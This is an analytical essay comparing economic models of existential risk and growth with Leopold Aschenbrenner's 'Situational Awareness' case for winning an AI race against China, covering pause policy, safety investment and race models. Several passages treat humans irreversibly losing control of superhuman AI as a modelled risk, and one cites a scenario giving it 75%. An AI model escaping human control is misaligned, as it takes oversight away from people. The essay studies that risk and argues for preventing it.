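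A simple case shows why there might be such a rate. Suppose ζ is 2, and let v be the speed of progress. The risk of crossing one level of technology is then a/v + b × v, where a is the danger of staying there and b the danger of moving on. The total is smallest when v is the square root of a/b. This best speed is above zero whenever a is, but if a is very small compared with b, it may be far below today's speed. A positive best speed rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course, but it doesn't show whether the world should speed up or slow down now.

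Web Smith takes the result much further in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, writing that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions" and applying the lesson to online shopping brands. But Smith also quotes a passage from the December 2025 text in which faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning each further increase in the pace adds more danger than the last. That condition doesn't seem narrow for a technology that people struggle to monitor.

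### Speeding up everything at once

The 2024 result applies to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Another version of the abstract, which lists Aschenbrenner first, leaves out this qualification and says that acceleration typically decreases the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much depends on it with a counterexample of their own. Let the hazard rate be A × x, where x now stands for protective policies and tools that improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to A:

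x = 1/(1 + t)²

A = (1 + t)^k

If k is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If somebody speeds up A so that k becomes 1.5, the dangerous technology arrives long before the protection against it, so the cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of surviving falls to zero.

Speeding up AI alone could have this effect. More capable systems would arrive sooner, while laws, institutions and methods for controlling those systems might take as long to develop as before. Rice had raised two such arguments in 2019. Wei Dai had argued that safe human-level AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and was getting less effort, so slower growth would give safety researchers time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. Holness-Tofts replied that what matters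 is how much people spend on safety, and that extra time is of little use to a poor and reckless society. That is a fair answer about growth in general, but it doesn't justify speeding up AI without spending more on safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more against pandemics than changing the speed of all research. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulation, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, please!, overlooks much of this. It suggests that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to the risk. That is true only if the risk depends on the time spent at each step, and if hurrying doesn't make the steps themselves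 less safe.

### Later models of AI risk

Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" considers the separate question of how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. According to Faster, please!, Jones finds that people who dislike risk should be very cautious and that even infinite wealth might not justify the gamble, although they might accept more risk if AI also helped them live longer. The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In Jones's model, existing technology poses no danger, so stopping is safe and the benefits of each advance have to outweigh its risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the danger of stopping at existing technology. How much that matters for AI depends on how large the other dangers are and how much AI would reduce them.

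Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even unlikely AI catastrophes justify substantial investment in AI safety, and that the world currently invests too little. This fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model better than a general call for faster growth does, because nothing in the model implies that growth is a better use of money than safety.

The value of a pause depends on whether people learn while they wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their model that the dangers are already known. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) instead assume that people learn how dangerous a technology is both by using it and as time passes. They prove that society gets the best worst-case guarantee when regulators cap how fast a company can scale up the technology and adjust the cap as they learn.

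*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), comes closest to testing the rewrite's argument on AI. Gan cites a version of the rewrite dated 5 January 2026 and uses its distinction between risk that builds up with time and risk that comes with progress. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger systems, and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous.

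The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. If safety research achieves nothing, the rewritten version's argument holds. In that case, limiting research computing so that the transition takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with each dangerous system for longer.

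The answer can reverse if safety research works. In one of Gan's policies, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can follow the path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Customers lose about 13% of the value of the services they would have had over five years.

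Gan stresses that these figures are judgements, not estimates. The 75% is far higher than the 5% to 10% typical in surveys of AI researchers, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the two sides disagree about whether people can build protection while the technology stands still. Waiting is valuable if they can, but dangerous if protection comes only with more advanced technology.

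Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rules and treats its rivals as a fixed deadline. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two companies choose their own speeds. When the danger is high enough, both going slowly is stable but both racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable, so the companies can end up racing even though neither would gain by speeding up if both were going slowly.

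## Rival states and the later argument for winning the AI race

In both versions of the growth model, a single planner decides how much the world spends on safety, but the real world has about 200 governments, some of which have nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

### The missing rivals

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, thinks this assumption removes nearly all of the problem. Shlegeris quoted his criticism at length in the comments on Aschenbrenner's forum post. Shulman argues that a planner who acted for everyone would spend nothing on detonating nuclear bombs in war, so there would be no nuclear arsenals. After the first SARS outbreak, such a planner would have invested enough in surveillance, protective equipment and research to stop COVID-19. It would also spend far more on renewable energy and AI safety research, and no company or country would take risks with AI to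 beat another.

Shulman blames externalities and conflict for the difference. A country that pays for safety protects everyone, but even the largest country contains only a small fraction of the people who benefit. Politicians care more about their careers than about national outcomes, and each voter or donor has only a tiny share of the stakes. Conflict adds dangers that nobody would choose on behalf of the whole world. A state may spend heavily on weapons and risky technology because it fears conquest, and Shulman argues that this fear can drive spending however high consumption gets. He thinks that if states solved these problems, they could have both very low risk and high consumption.

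Externalities alone would weaken the growth argument but not reverse it, since growth would still lead to safety, though much later. If ten equal countries share the world and each counts only the benefits to its own people, each values safety at a tenth of what the planner would. In the 2019 model, with gamma at 1.5, the value of life eventually rises with the square root of consumption. These countries would therefore have to become about 100 times richer to take as much care as the planner, which would take about 460 years at 1% growth.

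Fear of conquest weakens the paper's argument more, because a richer state can buy more weapons as well as more safety. Similarly, another commenter, kbog, was unsure in 2020 whether underinvestment in safety would overturn the paper's main conclusions, but worried more that competition between states could.

### The planner as a best case

Aschenbrenner had already conceded part of this in the 2019 draft. He writes that safety from existential catastrophe is a global public good, so countries are unlikely to spend the optimal amount on it. He also warns readers not to take his curve as a prediction of what any particular country will do.

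Aschenbrenner keeps the planner for two reasons. First, nobody can know what institutions will exist over the centuries the model covers, but he expects them to aim at the best allocation, so the planner is a "rough proxy" for what they do. Second, the planner's choice marks what he calls the "democratic possibilities frontier", the most safety a democracy could deliver. Even perfect institutions, which took full account of how each country's choices affect the others, would still answer to an impatient public.

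The frontier is useful as a limit. It shows that the best possible government would respond to growth by buying more safety, but real governments may be a long way inside it. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to longtermism. If they are right, public impatience isn't what holds governments back.

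The "rough proxy" defence also depends on institutions having time to improve. They might approach the ideal over several centuries, but they have little chance of doing so if the danger arrives within a few years, as Aschenbrenner later came to believe it would.

### From a distant risk to a near one

In 2021 Aschenbrenner still thought the most dangerous kind of AI was probably far off. That August he reviewed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith was worried about systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand how to gain power. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) put the chance that such systems would be feasible and affordable by 2070 at 25%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%.

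At that time, rivalry made him more optimistic. He described China as a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, and argued that competition generally keeps such agents in check, as he expected it to do with AI. He also thought society was far too cautious about new technology. In 2020 no country ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. He believed these trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines at least six months sooner and given a country that ran them a huge advantage. Carlsmith replied that people are sometimes much less careful, as in gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Despite his optimism about rivalry, Aschenbrenner already listed the possibility of China getting AI first as a risk worth working on.

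By the spring of 2023, Aschenbrenner was writing about AI as a near-term problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Alignment means getting such systems to do reliably what their operators intend. He estimated that about 300 people in the world worked on alignment, compared with 100,000 or more on AI in general. Existing methods relied on people judging an AI system's output and would stop working once its plans or code became too complicated for people to follow.

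He thought the problem was solvable, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years. That averages about 0.26% a year, or two and a half times the present-day hazard rate for all man-made dangers in his 2019 simulation.

In the companion post *Want to win the AGI race? Solve alignment*, he argued that society would force developers to be careful. Americans had gone from ignoring COVID-19 to locking down within weeks, and he expected a similarly intense, if clumsy, reaction to frightening AI systems. A company that couldn't show its system was safe might be unable to release it, so solving alignment would help America beat China. Safety also comes from public demand in the growth model, but there the demand rises over generations as people grow richer, while here fear could produce it within weeks.

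In April 2023 he set out the race argument more fully in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He wrote that AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever built, so the United States had to build it before China did and be able to control it. He wanted a crash programme of alignment research and independent testing of new models. He opposed the six-month pause that campaigners were then demanding, arguing that developers would use it to prepare a bigger training run and that too few people were ready to use the time for alignment. He accepted that a pause might make sense later. He thanked Shulman, among others, for comments on the draft.

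### The race in "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that brought these ideas together. He had by then worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

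The argument starts with a forecast that AGI will arrive around 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, AI systems would then take over AI research and speed it up, leading to superintelligence, or AI vastly smarter than people, about a year later. A country with superintelligence could do decades of military research in a few years.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the technological lead of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even allow a country to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons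 before anyone could launch them.

Aschenbrenner expects China to compete by building faster and stealing ideas. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thinks better algorithms might soon be worth as much to American companies as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but he considers the companies' security so poor that China could steal the algorithms. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will take charge, the leading companies will merge, and Congress will spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

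Losing the AI race could have permanent consequences. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings, but a dictator with superintelligence could have robot soldiers and police who always obey. Aschenbrenner excluded lasting global tyranny from his 2019 definition of catastrophe, but by 2024 he considered it one of the main dangers.

He also hopes to make AI safe by winning the race. With a two-year lead, America could delay for six months at a critical moment to work on alignment and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, it would have no room to delay, and he thinks it would almost certainly race ahead out of fear. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept limits on dangerous weapons and rules for AI safety in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

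Under this plan, an American-led coalition would take on a role like the planner's, with enough power to choose safety for the whole world and enforce it. But winning wouldn't make the coalition value everyone's survival equally, as the planner does.

### What a lead is worth

Shulman had modeled this problem with Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). In their model, teams can give up safety to improve their chances of building powerful AI first. Currie's draft thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), combines this race with the model from Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma".

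Two teams choose how much AI to use. Each unit of AI raises consumption by about 10% and adds about a 1% risk of catastrophe. One team starts some number of units ahead, so the other must use that many more to overtake it. The loser consumes less than the winner, 30% less in the example below.

A planner would stop at 40 units, which leaves a 67% chance of survival. If the head start is only 1.8 units, Currie calculates that the leader has to use about 140 units before the follower gives up, and the chance of survival falls to about 25%. By then people are about a million times richer. Rich people care less about losing 30% of their consumption than about staying alive, so wealth does eventually end the race, but it takes far too long.

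The result should be even worse than Currie calculates, because the calculation leaves out the extra consumption the follower would gain by using more AI to overtake. Including that gain lowers the chance of survival to about 9%. It also raises the head start the leader needs to behave like the planner, from Currie's 3.6 units to about 29. With a lead that large, the follower would have to accept an additional 25% risk of catastrophe to win.

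Wealth helps in this model only because losing costs money. If the loser instead faces some chance of being killed, the follower weighs one risk of death against another, and wealth hardly affects the choice. With a head start of 1.8 units, overtaking adds a risk of about 1.8%, so a follower who thinks defeat is more dangerous than that has a reason to keep racing. This is Shulman's point about conquest, and it fits "Situational Awareness", where defeat could mean permanent subjection.

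Currie's model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a leader has room for safety only if its lead is large. But the leader in the model starts out ahead, and both teams know by how much. A real country has to build its lead while its rival watches, and the rival may speed up in response.

### Does the argument feed the race?

According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, "Situational Awareness" makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that the world failed to eliminate the existential threats of the twentieth century because states treated them as matters of national defence rather than of humanity's common survival.

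Fudenberg and Koh's race model suggests how this could happen. When racing and restraint are both stable, the outcome depends largely on what each side expects the other to do. If American leaders become convinced that China will race, they have a reason to race too, which in turn gives China a reason to race.

Aschenbrenner would answer that restraint isn't stable. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a little cheating wouldn't have changed much. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one secret programme could undermine a treaty. He therefore calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

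The strength of this reply depends on how easily a country could cheat. Aschenbrenner expects the largest computing cluster to need 100 gigawatts, the output of about 100 large nuclear reactors, which would be very hard to hide. In his 2021 review, he called computing power "uniquely well-suited to constraining by traditional, physical means". But he pointed out in his reply to Cowen that better chips and algorithms make powerful AI easier to build every year. A treaty that limited the biggest clusters might therefore work for some years and then weaken. He discusses the question in only a paragraph and a footnote, which is not enough to rule out cooperation.

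His own plan would also be unstable at one point, because China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres if America were about to pull ahead for good. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least initially, and hopes that the offer of a deal would prevent one.

Rob Bensinger raises a different objection in *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. He thinks researchers are unlikely to learn how to control vastly superhuman AI in time, and that Aschenbrenner's plan gives up on every scenario in which they fail. In those scenarios, beating China wouldn't help because nobody could control the AI.

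Governments have not followed the essay closely. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later assessment, finds his narrative more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls contradicted the security response he expected. This departure from the essay is weak evidence against the charge that he created the race, since people can adopt his view of China without his precautions.

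The race argument also has supporters among AI companies. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that America should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. But in July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

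### Growth and the race compared

| | Growth model | "Situational Awareness" |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One planner for the whole world | The US government, with allied democracies |
| What creates the danger | Consumption in 2019, technology in the rewrite | Uncontrolled AI, new weapons and lasting tyranny |
| What buys safety | Wealth | A lead over China |
| Timescale | Centuries in 2019, decades to the peak in the rewrite | Years |
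| What slowing down does | Prolongs exposure to existing dangers | Helps a leader with time to spare, but may let a rival win |

In both arguments, humanity has to get through a dangerous period, and standing still won't keep it safe. Aschenbrenner also reuses some of the language. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of "Situational Awareness", he attacks "e/accs", online enthusiasts for faster technological progress, as "real stagnationists" because they don't take AGI seriously.

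But the two arguments conflict on whether to speed up technology in general. The growth model supports doing so, especially when dangerous and protective technologies advance together. In a race, however, faster progress could reduce the leader's margin for safety. If both countries start developing AI twice as fast, a two-year lead shrinks to one year, even though the gap in technology is the same.

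Growth in Aschenbrenner's 2019 model comes from ideas that everyone can use, but in 2024 he wanted America to keep its most valuable ideas secret so that China couldn't use them.

Aschenbrenner doesn't connect the two arguments in the 2024 chapters on China and the closing outlook, or in the three posts from 2023. Commentators have, including Faster, please!, which discusses "Situational Awareness" together with the growth paper. The December 2024 rewrite lists him at both Situational Awareness LP, his investment firm, and the Global Priorities Institute, so he still put his name to the growth argument six months after publishing the essay. The December 2025 version, which also carries his name, still relies on a planner. But Trammell is the first author and was the contact for the 2024 version, so neither version is good evidence of how much weight Aschenbrenner now gives to growth.

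Aschenbrenner was already worried about China before 2024, and he never presents the race argument as a retraction, but he did change his mind about competition. In 2021 he expected it to keep dangerous agents in check and thought society would be cautious despite it. By 2024 he feared that a close race would lead people to abandon caution.

He had also come to expect powerful AI much sooner, which may explain most of the change. In the 2019 model, five years of growth at 1% would raise the value of a year of life from 4 to only about 4.15 times annual consumption. Even if growth makes people safer over centuries, that increase is far too small to protect them from a superintelligence built before 2030.
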